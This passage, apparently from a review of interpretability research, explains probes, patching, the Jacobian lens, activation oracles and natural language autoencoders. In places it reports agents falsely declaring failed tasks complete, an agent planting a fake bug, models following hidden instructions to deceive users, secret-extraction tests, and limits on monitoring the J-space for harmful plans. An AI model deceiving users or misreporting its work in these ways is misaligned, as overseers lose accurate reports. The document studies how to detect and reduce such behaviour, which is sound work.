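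The score for *N* steps is the share of mazes in which the decoder gets all of the first *N* moves right. Random guessing among four moves would get all *N* right with probability 0.25^*N*.

| Moves that must all be right | Decoder | Activations recorded | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.5% | After reasoning | 25% |
| 1 | 41.5% | Before reasoning | 25% |
| 5 | 7.3% | Before reasoning | 0.1% |
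| 7 | 3.8% | Before reasoning | 0.006% |

Reasoning made the model's moves easier to decode from its activations, but only up to four moves ahead. From five moves on, activations from before the reasoning gave better predictions. Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts what the activations represent from the broader layout of the maze towards the next move. Consistent with this, the accuracy of a decoded map of the maze fell from 75% to 60% after reasoning.

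The 7.3% accuracy is about 75 times better than random guessing, but random guessing is a very weak baseline here. An agent heading for a goal to its lower right mostly needs only two of the four moves. Guessing between those two would get five moves right about 3% of the time in an open maze, and more often if the guesses also favored straight routes. The activations encode roughly where the agent and the goal are, so the decoder may be filling in a plausible route between the two locations without the model having planned one.

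A baseline built from common sequences of moves would have been a harder test. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) made a similar comparison for ordinary text, using probes to predict the token a model would write several positions later. At eight positions ahead, the probes did no better than a baseline that used only each token's frequency.

Patching also gave no evidence that the model follows a plan. Replacing activations in a single layer, at the positions where the researchers had decoded the map and the moves, did not change the model's actions. The actions changed only when the researchers replaced activations in all layers at once, either at the positions of the maze or just before the answer. Bush and colleagues, by contrast, could send their Sokoban agent along a different route by editing the route they had decoded. The maze result is evidence that the model has some information about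 coming moves, but much weaker evidence that it has a plan.

### Ruling out a probe's own learning

The simplest check on the probe itself is to shuffle the training labels and repeat the whole procedure. Shuffled labels carry no information, so accuracy above chance on the test data must come from a mistake, such as test examples leaking into training. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) did this for a probe that sorted descriptions into ten emotions. With shuffled labels, the probe's accuracy was 10.6%, close to the 10% expected by chance, so there was no sign of a leak. With the real labels it reached 63.6%, but a classifier based on word counts reached 54.6%.

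Shuffling labels can't detect a probe that memorises its material. Hewitt and Liang designed control tasks to do this in 2019. In their best-known example, a probe has to name the part of speech of each word in a sentence. The control task instead gives every word in the vocabulary a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears, so "cat" might always be a 7 and "run" always a 3. The language model can't have learned these labels in training, so a probe can succeed only by learning which label goes with which word. Because the same words appear in the test data, memorising their labels improves the probe's test score, which it wouldn't do if the labels were shuffled.

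Hewitt and Liang subtract a probe's accuracy on the control task from its accuracy on the real task and call the difference selectivity. A probe that scores 97% on the real task and 92% on the control may be accurate mostly because it memorized its training examples. They found that linear probes tended to be more selective than probes with an extra layer, even when both were about equally accurate on the real task.

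The same idea applies to tool calls. If the same tools appear in the training and test requests, a probe could learn that requests offering a weather tool usually end in a call, while those offering only a volume control usually don't. A control task would give every tool a random label and test how well the same kind of probe learned them. A high score would mean the probe could succeed on the real task by recognising the tools.

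### Removing and replacing what was read

A selective probe that beats a good text baseline still hasn't shown that the model uses the information. One test is to remove it. If a probe reads the choice along the direction *w*, the researcher can flatten the activation *h* in that direction:

*h*′ = *h* − ((*w* · *h*) / (*w* · *w*)) *w*.

After this step, *w* · *h*′ is zero for every example, so the probe can no longer distinguish between the examples. The same information may still be present along a different direction, so the researcher trains a new probe, removes its direction too, and repeats the process until linear probes do no better than chance.

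Elazar and colleagues applied this method to the language model BERT in 2021 and called it amnesic probing. They compared the damage with that from removing the same number of random directions, since any large deletion can harm a model. How easily a probe could decode a property was a poor predictor of how much BERT's word predictions worsened when that property was removed. Researchers can therefore use the method to check whether information that is easy to decode is also important to the model. However, later layers may recover the deleted information in a non-linear form, and the deleted directions may also carry something else that the model needs.

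Patching can test whether an activation carries the choice without deleting anything. If one run ends in a tool call and another does not, copying an activation that carries the choice from the first run into the second should produce a call. But copying a whole activation also copies everything else in it, including the topic and wording of the request. Researchers often want to copy only the part along one direction, but this can create a misleading result that Makelov, Lange and colleagues described in 2023.

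A network with two internal numbers can show the problem. The first number is 1 when the input favours a tool call and −1 when it doesn't, but nothing later in the network uses it. The second is 0 for every input, although changing it would change the output. The activation is (−1, 0) in the run without a call and (1, 0) in the run with one. Copying the whole activation from one run to the other leaves the output unchanged, because the second number stays at 0.

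Now suppose that the researcher patches only along the diagonal direction *u* = (1, 1)/√2. The amounts along *u* are −1/√2 in the first run and 1/√2 in the second, so the patch adds the difference:

(−1, 0) + √2 · *u* = (−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1).

The second number is now 1, and the output changes. The patch has used a number that the network ignores to change one that it never normally uses, but a researcher could mistake the result for evidence of the direction that carries the choice. Methods that search for whichever direction changes the output most are especially likely to find one that combines two such numbers.

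To detect the illusion, Makelov and colleagues split the direction into the part that later computation uses and the part that it does not use. In this example, later computation uses only the second number. That number is 0 in both runs, so patching it alone has no effect, which reveals the illusion.

In a reply, Wu, Geiger and others argued that this test is too strict. A network can spread one piece of information over many numbers, only some of which later layers use directly, so even a reasonable and desirable explanation would count as an illusion. They also attributed the illusions that Makelov and colleagues found in real models to how that group trained and evaluated its patches. Both sides accept the arithmetic of the example but disagree about how often such illusions mislead researchers in practice. Until this is clearer, a patch along one direction is more convincing if copying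 the whole activation there also works and if steering has the expected effect on new examples.

### Information that doesn't reach the decision

Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues copied whole activations, so the two-number illusion doesn't undermine their result. They investigated why the models declared tasks complete when a probe could detect that the last step had failed. They ran the models on pairs of situations that differed in one respect, such as what the screen showed or whether the log contained a claim of success. Then, one layer at a time, they copied the activation at the position where the model gives its answer from one run to the other, and measured how much of the difference in the decision this reproduced.

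In a model with 32 layers, copying the activation at layer 24 reproduced 60% of the effect of the phone screen but only 25% of the effect of a claim in the log. By layer 30, the figure for the claim was 62%. The screen thus affects the choice at earlier layers than the log does. After a failed step with a false claim of success, the four models tested in all three settings chose to stop, move on or buy in 53% to 100% of cases.

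The researchers used a probe on a middle layer to veto such decisions when it indicated that the step had failed. They added artificial failures to have enough cases to study. With the probe, the agents' success rate rose from 42.5% to 61.2% in the household simulator and from 8.5% to 13.5% in the web shop. Random vetoes at a similar rate also raised the household figure, to 58.2%, because most of the vetoed steps had failed and were worth retrying. In the web shop, random vetoes lowered success to 4.5%, so the improvement there depended on which decisions the probe vetoed.

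The probe had to be trained on the agent's own runs. When the researchers instead trained it on paired situations they had constructed, it vetoed 95% of purchases in the web shop and success fell to 2.5%. Probes trained on such pairs had scored perfectly on held-out examples, so a high held-out score does not guarantee that a probe will work on a different kind of data.

In *Claim Laundering*, the probe could read a single fact that the models largely ignored. Dai, Wang and Xie (2026), in *All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer*, found a similar gap when a model has to combine many facts. They showed vision-language models a set of cards, each describing an item's cost, weight, colour and compatibility with other items, and asked them to choose a few compatible items that fitted the budgets. With eight cards, Qwen2.5-VL-3B answered every question about the individual cards correctly in 90.5%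 of cases but made a valid selection in only 5.75%. Three other models did little better, making valid selections in at most 12.5% of cases.

Before each of these models began its answer, probes could predict whether a card belonged to the valid selection, with an average AUROC of 0.685 to 0.729. This falls well short of decoding a full solution, because the probes treated each card separately, and cards that each look likely may break a rule when combined. The probes might also have learned that cheap, light items tend to belong to valid selections. Dai and colleagues therefore don't claim that the models had solved the problem internally.

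They also tested whether replacing activations could correct a wrong answer. They made one unsuitable card look attractive without changing the valid selection, and kept the cases where this misled the model. They then replaced the activations at every position of the altered prompt with those from the original. In four-card problems, doing this at the first layer restored a valid answer from Qwen2.5-VL-3B in 96% of cases, which is unsurprising because it is almost the same as giving the model the original prompt. It still worked in 88% of cases at layer 24, but in only 3% at layer 27, about three quarters of the way through the network.

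Dai and colleagues also trained probes to predict whether the model's answer would be valid. With eight cards, these probes had an AUROC of only 0.521 to 0.611. Probes could therefore identify moderately well which cards belonged in the answer, but could barely predict whether the model would choose them.

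## Separating reportable from unreportable contents with the Jacobian lens

Probes, patching and steering can show that a model encodes and uses a fact, but not whether it could put that fact into words. Claude encodes and uses a count of the characters in a line, for example, but doesn't normally mention it. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic try to find the reportable part of an activation without asking the model anything. Their method, the Jacobian lens (J-lens), lists the words that an activation tends to make the model say, now or later. They then test, mostly in Claude Sonnet 4.5, whether the model relies on this part of its activations when it answers questions, reasons and acts.

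### From a small change to a list of words

Suppose a researcher slightly raises one number in the residual stream, at one layer and one token position. This change passes through the later layers and shifts the numbers in the final layer, at that position and at later ones. If raising the first number by 0.01 raises a number in the final layer by 0.02, the ratio of the second change to the first is 2. A Jacobian is the table of all such ratios. For very small changes, doubling the change doubles its effect, so the table is enough to predict the effect of any small change.

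A Jacobian from one prompt mixes up what an activation generally disposes the model to say with the use that this particular prompt makes of it. Gurnee and colleagues therefore average over many prompts. If *h*(ℓ, *t*) is the residual stream at layer ℓ and position *t*, they compute

*J* = average of ∂*h*(final, *t*′) / ∂*h*(ℓ, *t*),

over all starting positions *t*, all positions *t*′ from *t* onwards, and 1,000 prompts. A ratio that is 2 in half of the prompts and −2 in the other half averages out to zero, while one that is close to 2 everywhere survives.

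The model already has a fixed table *W* that turns the final layer's vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary. To read an activation *h* from an earlier layer, the lens converts it with *J* and then applies *W*:

scores = *W* · norm(*J* · *h*),

where "norm" is a rescaling that the model itself applies before its output. The highest-scoring tokens form the word list. Each token also gets its own direction at every layer, called its J-lens vector.

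The logit lens, which Sandmann and colleagues used on Leela, leaves out *J* and applies *W* directly. This assumes that every layer stores information in the same format as the last one, which is roughly true late in the network and false earlier. On one prompt, the model had to work out "Mars" to reach the answer "red". The J-lens listed "color", then "Mars", then "red" in successively later layers. The logit lens also found "Mars" and "red", but gave only meaningless fragments below layer 58 (layers are numbered by percentage of the network's depth). A third method, the tuned lens, is trained to predict the model's final output from each layer. It listed "red" from layer 38 onwards and mostly missed "Mars".

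The J-lens is the worst of the three at predicting the model's next word. Gurnee and colleagues accept this because they want to find the steps that come before the answer. On six sets of prompts with known intermediate steps, the J-lens recovered those steps more reliably than the other two, although its lead over the logit lens was modest on two of the sets.

### The J-space

A vocabulary has more tokens than an activation has numbers, so a long enough sum of J-lens vectors could reproduce any activation at all, including contents that the model could never express. To prevent this, the researchers allow only short sums with no negative amounts:

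*h* ≈ *c*₁*v*₁ + *c*₂*v*₂ + … + *c*ₖ*v*ₖ, with every *c* ≥ 0 and *k* usually at most 25.

The J-space is the set of all points that such a sum can equal. An activation's J-space part is the point in this set nearest to the activation. These parts typically account for less than a tenth of the variance in the activations.

The limit of 25 reflects how many J-lens vectors are usually active above chance, and it overstates how many separate ideas the J-space holds. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of them appeared in the lens at any point, and only one or two in any single layer. The lens is useful from about layer 38 to layer 92. In the first third of the network its lists are mostly noise, and in the last few layers it shows little besides the next word.

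### Does the model report from the J-space?

The simplest test asks the model to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Just before the answer, the lens lists "Soccer", and the model answers "Soccer". To find out whether the answer depends on this, Gurnee and colleagues exchange two words inside the activation. Let *c*ₛ and *c*ᵣ be the amounts of the vectors *v*ₛ for "soccer" and *v*ᵣ for "rugby". Swapping the amounts gives

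*h*′ = *h* + (*c*ₛ − *c*ᵣ)(*v*ᵣ − *v*ₛ),

and leaves everything else in the activation alone. After the swap, the model answers "Rugby".

The researchers chose these vectors for their effect on words, so this result is less impressive than it looks. To test whether the rest of what the model represents about rugby could have the same effect, they built concept vectors without the J-lens, using the method Lindsey used for concept injection, and split each one into a J-space part (a sum of 16 J-lens vectors) and a remainder. The J-space part accounted for only 6% to 7% of a typical concept vector's variance, but swapping along it moved the new item into the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder.

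Even that 5% depended on the J-space. A later layer might read the concept from the remainder and write it back in reportable form. When the researchers blocked this route by holding the relevant J-space amounts at their values from an undisturbed run (clamping), the effect of the remainder fell to zero.

The comparison is harder to interpret because the researchers scaled all the changes to the same size. A part with 6% or 7% of the variance is only about a quarter as long as the whole vector, so equal scaling enlarges it considerably relative to the remainder. The 59% and 5% therefore measure how strongly each part affects reports at equal size, not how much each contributes without intervention.

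A version of the injected-thought experiment partly addresses this. The researchers began the model's reply with a claim to have detected a thought and left the model to name it. When each was injected at its most effective strength, the J-space part produced correct reports nearly as often as the J-lens vectors themselves. The remainder produced few, even at several times the strength. Because the researchers supplied the claim of detection, this tests only whether the model can name the concept.

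With no injection, the model's most likely answer was "elephant". This report was false, since no concept had been injected, but it may still have reflected something in the activations. "Elephant" already ranked near the top of the lens output at a comma in the question, before the model began to reply. The false report is therefore not clear evidence for Lederman and Mahowald's view that models make up the concept they name.

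### Reasoning that never reaches the output

The J-space would be of limited use for finding plans if it affected only what the model names, so Gurnee and colleagues tested questions with an unstated middle step, such as "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens lists "spider", which appears in neither the question nor the answer. When they replaced "spider" with "ant", the model answered 6 instead of 8. Across 50 such questions, swaps produced the predicted answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

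Swapping the middle step took effect earlier than swapping the answer directly, by a median of about 17% of the network's depth. If the "ant" vector had worked only because it contains a trace of "6", both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

They then repeated the splitting test on 90 such questions. They found a vector for each middle step by averaging activations over prompts that implied the same concept through different clues. The J-space part accounted for 10% to 15% of the variance in this test.

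| What the researchers swapped | New item among the five likeliest answers | Answer to a two-step question changed as predicted |
|---|---|---|
| The J-lens vectors themselves | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part of a separately built vector | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder of that vector | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the J-space clamped | 0% | 6% |

The right-hand column is the better evidence because the lens's construction doesn't guarantee that a vector chosen for making the model say "ant" will also affect a calculation about legs. Its effect on saying "ant" is expected, since it was chosen for that. The 28% shows that the remainder does affect reasoning too, but mostly through the J-space, since clamping reduced the figure to 6%.

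In one experiment, the prompt gave the model a history of choices between A and B that ended in A, and stated that the last outcome had made it either happy or sad. The model had to consider whether to repeat or switch, then answer with a single letter. The lens listed words such as "repeat" when the outcome was happy and "switch" when it was sad, and swapping these contents reversed the choice in both directions. An observer could have predicted the choice just as well from the prompt, so the experiment shows that the model uses the contents the lens finds, but not that the lens reveals more than the prompt does.

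To largely remove the J-space, the researchers erased the ten most active J-lens vectors at each position, except those for words the model was about to output. When they did this over a wide band of layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell to almost zero, while accuracy on multiple-choice questions and on finding answers in a given text was almost unaffected. Accuracy on mathematical problems fell much less when the model could write out its reasoning than when it had to answer directly, presumably because the written steps replaced what it would otherwise have held in the J-space.

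### Breaking lines with and without a question

The line-breaking experiment tests whether information can guide what the model does without passing through the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model short passages broken into lines of a fixed width, and varied only what they asked it to do. In one task it simply continued the text. In another it stated the number of characters in a line, and in a third it gave the first letter of that number. They then repeated each task with a swap that turned every number in the forties into the matching number in the sixties, at every position. For one passage, the results were:

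| Task | Numbers in the lens | Normal result | Result after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the text | None | Breaks the line at about the right column | Same break |
| State the count | At 20 positions | "46" | "65" |
| Give the first letter of the count | At more positions still | "F" | "S" |

In the third task, the model needs the count for a further step but never outputs a number. The count still appears in the J-space, so the numbers in the lens can't simply be the answer the model is about to output.

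The pattern held across all 11 passages. The model did each task correctly on nearly every trial. When the model had to state or use the count, its answers reliably followed the swap, while the line breaks did not. (The exact counterpart of 46 would have been 66. The lens often lists neighbouring numbers too, such as 39 and 41 for a line of 40 characters, which might explain an answer that is off by one.)

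The unchanged line break adds little evidence beyond the observation that no numbers appeared in the lens. In the swap formula, the size of the change depends on the difference between how much of each number is present. When neither is present, both amounts are close to zero, so the swap does almost nothing.

The experiment also doesn't locate the count that Sonnet 4.5 uses to break lines, whereas *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* did locate it for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Finding the count in Sonnet 4.5 and checking how much of it lies in the J-space would make the case much stronger.

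### Swapping the language of a passage

In a second experiment, the model read a Spanish passage that never named its language. The word "Spanish" appeared in the lens for every task, so swapping it for "French" made a real change each time, which avoids the problem of swapping something that isn't there.

After the swap, the model answered "French" when asked which language the passage was in. It named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language, and the franc instead of the peseta when asked for the currency before the euro. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. It also still noticed when a French sentence interrupted the Spanish, even though its J-space representation of the surrounding language was now "French" too. Across eight passages, answers to direct questions about the language and to questions that built on it matched the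 swapped-in language on essentially every trial, while the other two tasks were largely unaffected.

"Spanish" was therefore present in the J-space during the continuation but did not determine it. Someone monitoring the lens would have read a true and relevant fact, but might have wrongly assumed that changing it would change the model's behaviour. The researchers made the swap only at the tokens of the question, so the passage kept its original activations. The model may have picked up the language from those activations when it continued the text, by a route that bypasses the word "Spanish".

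### What a question changes

While the model is only breaking lines, it doesn't mention the count, and nothing in the lens suggests that it could. Yet it answers correctly as soon as someone asks for the count. A fact absent from the J-space at a given moment isn't then in the form the model reports from, but a question can bring it into that form, so the fact may still be reportable.

The same thing happened with grammar. Gurnee and colleagues showed the model a passage that called for an adjective next. When they asked for the next word, it supplied an adjective, but the word "adjective" was nowhere in the lens. When they asked what part of speech should come next, "adjective" appeared at three positions while the model was reading the very same passage. (They had put the question before the passage in both cases.)

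This complicates interviews, because a model that correctly answers "46" may have put the count into reportable form only when asked, not while it was breaking lines. The model may even have counted the characters again to answer, a possibility that the maze study by Okcu and colleagues also left open. To rule out a recount, researchers would have to alter the count that controls the line breaks and see whether the reported number changes with it.

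Some steps of a calculation may be harder to bring into the J-space. When Claude calculates (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens shows 21, then 42, then 49, at successively later layers. Replacing 21 or 42 with another number changes the answer to match the new arithmetic. But replacing 4 or 17 has essentially no effect, and 21 appears already calculated, so the first addition seems to happen outside the J-space.

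That might help explain why Claude 3.5 Haiku described the school method when asked how it had added 36 and 59. The model could have had the result, but not the procedure, in reportable form. Dehaene and Naccache (2026) make much the same connection in their invited commentary, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, and compare the model's explanation to the fictitious ones people give of their own mental processes. They add that the evidence is still thin.

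Withholding a concept, by contrast, seems to need the J-space. In one test, the model read sentences that implied a concept, such as France, and was asked either to name it or to name something else of the same kind. After the concept's J-lens vector was erased in the earlier part of the useful band, the model could still name France when asked to, but it failed to avoid France about five times as often as before. If this holds for more serious secrets, a model that deliberately withholds an answer would be easier to catch with the lens than one that has no access to the answer. That is far from certain, because the test used only 63 harmless sentences and the model was explicitly told to avoid the word.

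### What the lens can miss

An empty lens reading is less informative about numbers than about countries, which matters for the line-breaking result. Gurnee and colleagues tested whether a single swap could change the answers to several different questions about the same thing, such as a country's capital, language and continent. Swapping one country for another worked in 42 of 48 trials, but swapping one number word for another in questions about numbers worked in none of 48. They suggest that the model may calculate with small numbers outside the J-space, or may store them in a form that doesn't match the vectors for the number words. If the second explanation is right, a count could be missing from the lens and still be available for report.

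The lens also has one vector per token, and many concepts need more than one token, so "blackmail" shows up as "black" and "photosynthesis" as "phot". The researchers therefore built a "template lens" from passages that lead up to each of about 12,700 common words. It recovered long words about as well as short ones. They also used it to replace Tchaikovsky with Beethoven, which changed the model's answer about the nationality of *Swan Lake*'s composer from Russian to German. But the template lens sometimes skips ahead to the answer, as the tuned lens does, and someone has to choose its vocabulary in advance.

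Even a correct list of words doesn't show how the words relate to each other. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" are easy to interpret together because the question makes the relation obvious. "Fake" is much harder to interpret. In Anthropic's examples, it appears both when a model recognises that search results are fabricated and when a model is fabricating something itself. Anyone using the lens to look for deception would need evidence beyond the word itself to tell these cases apart.

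Averaging over 1,000 ordinary prompts makes the lens general, but it also limits what the lens can detect. A pattern that leads to a particular word only in rare circumstances would contribute very little to the average, so the lens could easily miss a plan that a model would mention only under unusual conditions.

The lens found revealing words in models trained to misbehave, but Gurnee and colleagues don't claim that monitoring the J-space would catch every harmful plan. With enough training, a harmful behaviour could become automatic, as line-breaking has, and bypass the J-space.

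### Outside assessments

The idea of a workspace comes from neuroscience. Dehaene and Naccache, with Jean-Pierre Changeux, developed the theory that the brain consists largely of specialised processors working without awareness, and that information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that all the processors can read. Dehaene and Naccache regard the J-space as a landmark for their field, and single out the character count as a neat example of the same information moving from automatic to accessible processing on demand.

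Dehaene and Naccache also had reservations. In people, information enters the workspace all at once or not at all, and the first version of the study hadn't shown this for the J-space. Anthropic's researchers then fed the model a blend of two country names and found that the early layers tracked the proportions of the blend, while from about layer 38 the activations settled on one country or the other. Dehaene and Naccache accept this as evidence of a system with limited capacity, though they think it unclear whether its limits resemble human ones. They also note that the J-space has no dedicated units and that, unlike the brain's workspace, it has no loops to keep it active within a single pass through the network.

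The blending result suggests that the lens may miss options that a model considered and rejected. If the J-space generally settles on one interpretation as soon as it becomes readable, weaker alternatives may already be gone by the time the lens can detect them. The result comes from ambiguous words, and nobody has tested whether it holds for actions.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, overstates the evidence when it says that Claude, if asked what it's thinking about, will report what is in the J-space. A model can represent something there without mentioning it. In one of the study's experiments, the researchers began Claude's reply with the option it had previously rejected in a choice between two outcomes, such as better animal welfare and cheaper food. The word "BUT" then appeared strongly in the lens, yet the model argued for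 the option it had been given in 88% of cases and backtracked only once. Nobody asked Claude whether it had an objection, so we don't know whether it would have reported one if asked.

Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic's study of its own models, whose activations outsiders can't inspect. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) includes a contribution from Neel Nanda, who leads language-model interpretability at Google DeepMind and independently replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model. Anthropic has also released code for the lens and helped set up a public demonstration on open models. This work on open models makes it less likely that the findings are peculiar to Claude. But Anthropic invited all the commentators, and its researchers were revising the study partly in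 response to questions from Dehaene and Naccache, so the commentaries are less independent than a critical review by a group with no contact with the company would be.

### Changing behaviour by training reports

If a model reasons with the same representations it would use to report, changing what it would say about a situation should change how it acts there, even when nobody asks it anything. Gurnee and colleagues tested this prediction with a technique they call counterfactual reflection training.

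The researchers took 10,000 tasks from Anthropic's training environments, had Claude Haiku 4.5 begin each one, and interrupted it at a random turn with a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" To get good answers, they gave the model 20 principles from Anthropic's constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave, and had it write a reflection on the task in its own words. They then removed the principles and trained the model to write the reflection without them. This training covered only the words of the reflection, so the model never practised behaving differently in the task.

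Neither test included a request to reflect. In the first, the model took over from an agent that had failed to find a software bug and had planted a fake one. The model then had to summarise the agent's progress. Another model graded the summaries from 0 for openly admitting the fake to 1 for presenting it as a real bug. The average score fell from 0.25 to 0.07 after training. In the second test, the model played professional roles with hidden instructions to deceive, such as a legal assistant told to exaggerate risks to bring in more fees. Its deception score fell from 0.38 to 0.05, mostly because it more often refused the instruction and told the user about it.

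The J-space had changed too. Before the model wrote anything, words such as "ethical", "honestly" and "truth" now appeared in the lens more often than they had before training. The researchers erased the vectors for such words to see whether the improvement depended on them:

| Test | Original model | Original, vectors erased | Trained model | Trained, vectors erased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary after planting a fake bug | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
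| Role with a hidden instruction | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.23 |

In the first test, erasing the vectors undid most of the trained model's improvement and left the original model's score unchanged, as the theory predicts. The second result is less clear. The trained model kept about half of its improvement, and the original model also became more deceptive, so some of the effect comes from removing ethical concepts that were there before training.

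Here the researchers deliberately produced a change in behaviour similar to the one that self-prediction training caused by accident in *Strangers to Themselves*. But they compared the trained model only with the original, and 10,000 thoughtful reflections on honesty might make a model more honest wherever they appear in its training. Training another copy on the same reflections, attached to unrelated tasks, would show whether it matters that the model learned to give them in situations where it has to act.

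## Translating activations into sentences

The J-lens lists words without showing how they relate, so a reading such as "fake" is ambiguous. A sentence can show how the words relate, and several methods now use one language model to describe another's activations in sentences.

These methods are most useful when investigators don't yet know what to look for. A probe needs labelled examples, which an investigator with only a strange transcript can't provide. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes such a case, in which early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. Written descriptions of the model's activations repeatedly included the idea that the user's first language was really Russian, well before the reply began and often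 before the prompt offered any plausible cue. In five conversations, each with a reply in a different language, the descriptions mentioned that language early on and almost never mentioned other foreign languages. The researchers came to suspect the training data, where they found prompts translated into English but paired with responses still in the original language.

A probe might have detected the same state, but nobody would have thought to train one for it. When a researcher already knows what to look for, a probe takes less compute and is much easier to check.

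### Labelled directions and trained oracles

The oldest of these methods still produces a list. An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input after passing it through a restricted code. A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation *h* as a sum of directions that it has learned,

*h* ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*ₙ*d*ₙ, with every *f* ≥ 0,

and a typical version of its training minimises

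‖*h* − Σ *f*ᵢ*d*ᵢ‖² + λ Σ *f*ᵢ.

The first term penalises an inaccurate copy. The second penalises using many directions at once, so each activation ends up as a mixture of a few. This resembles the J-space, except that nobody ties the directions to words beforehand, so someone has to name each one by collecting the texts on which it is most active and looking for what they have in common. Šekrst and Geld (2026) note in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a label can predict when a direction is active but describe only something that tends to accompany the direction's real function. A concept that was rare in the training text may have no direction of its own.

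An activation oracle skips the naming. It is a copy of the model under study that has learned to answer questions about activations. Pan and colleagues introduced the task in 2024 as "LatentQA", and Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained oracles on a wider range of questions. The researcher runs the target model on some text and saves one or more activations. The oracle then receives a prompt containing a placeholder token for each saved activation, followed by a question. After the oracle's second layer, software adds each saved activation *v* to the placeholder's own activation *h*:

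*h*′ = *h* + ‖*h*‖ · *v* / ‖*v*‖.

The scaling gives the added vector the same length as *h*. It keeps the direction of the saved activation and throws away its strength.

Karvonen and colleagues used about a million training examples of three kinds. Some were questions about hidden instructions the target model was following, such as an instruction to talk like a pirate. Others were yes-or-no questions about a text, and the rest required the oracle to predict up to 20 tokens before or after the passage that the activations came from. The researchers already knew the right answer to every example, so an oracle has to generalise from these to the questions people care about.

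Oracles can sometimes identify secrets that a model has been trained not to reveal. One test used 20 versions of the open model Gemma-2-9B, each trained to help a user guess a secret word without ever saying it. Although the oracle was trained only on activations from the unmodified model, it named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier technique that reads activations. On two of the three kinds of secret tested, oracles also did at least as well as the best method that doesn't use activations, which was to have the model complete a sentence such as "The secret is...".

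Oracles nearly always answer, and Karvonen and colleagues found that they often guess wrongly without expressing doubt. An oracle can also base its guess on the wording of the question. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles and found that slightly rewording a question moved scores by up to 10 points in either direction. One such change was from "Why did the assistant answer with this?" to a question about whether the assistant had an ethical concern. When asked about an exchange on bypassing electronic locks, one oracle invented an explanation about memorable brand names. An oracle's failure to mention a concept is also weak evidence that the concept is absent, because, as *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) points out, an activation can contain a concept that the oracle can't put into words.

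### An autoencoder whose code is English

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) does not need a question. Like a sparse autoencoder, it learns by compressing activations and rebuilding them, but the compressed form is a short English text.

It consists of two models. The verbaliser is a full copy of the target model. It receives a fixed prompt asking for a description, in which the activation takes the place of one word, and it writes four or five short passages. The reconstructor is a copy of the target model cut off after the layer that the activation came from. It reads the description, without seeing the activation, and produces a vector. If *V* is the verbaliser and *R* the reconstructor, training minimises the average of

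‖*h* − *R*(*z*)‖², where *z* is a description that *V* writes for *h*.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained,

1 − (average of ‖*h* − *R*(*z*)‖²) / (average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²),

where *h̄* is the average activation. A reconstructor that ignored the description and always produced *h̄* would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1.

Training can't start with two unmodified copies of the model, because neither has been trained to take an activation in place of a word, and the verbaliser would write nonsense. The researchers therefore cut texts off at random points and had Claude Opus 4.5 write down what a language model reading each text would be "thinking about" when it stopped. The verbaliser learned to produce this summary from the activation at the cut, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activation from the summary. After this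 step alone, the reconstructions explained 0.3 to 0.4 of the variance in the activations. An NLA therefore begins by imitating Claude's guesses, made from the text alone, about what is going on inside the model. In this respect it resembles the human simulator described by Christiano, Cotra and Xu.

Reinforcement learning then trains the verbaliser to write descriptions that help the reconstructor. In the version for open models, the verbaliser writes several descriptions of the same activation, and the reconstructor turns each one back into a vector. Descriptions that lead to smaller errors receive higher rewards, and training makes them more likely. Meanwhile, the reconstructor is trained on the same descriptions by ordinary regression. A penalty keeps the verbaliser's writing close to its initial style.

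By the end of training, the NLAs for three Claude models explained 0.6 to 0.8 of the variance. For Gemma-3-27B, raising this figure from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 high-end GPUs. Using an NLA also takes a lot of compute. It generates around 500 tokens of description per activation, so the researchers find it impractical to cover every token of a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that NLAs still explain nearly as much of the variance in lightly fine-tuned descendants of a model, so each new version doesn't need an NLA trained from scratch.

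### One rhyme, three methods

Rhyme is a convenient test of planning because a person or a model may choose the last word of a line before writing the rest. Anthropic's researchers gave Claude the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and Claude added a second line about a hungry rabbit. Claude could have chosen "rabbit" before starting that line, or it could have written word by word and found the rhyme only at the end.

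In 2025, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues looked for the rhyme using an attribution graph, the same tool they used to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The graph shows how internal features contributed to one another and to the output. These features belong to a simplified stand-in for the model, so the graph is a hypothesis until researchers change a feature and observe the effect on the real model. For example, when asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the model activates a "Texas" feature before answering "Austin". When researchers replace Texas with California, it answers "Sacramento". In the couplet, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues found that Haiku was already considering endings such as "rabbit" at the end of the first line.

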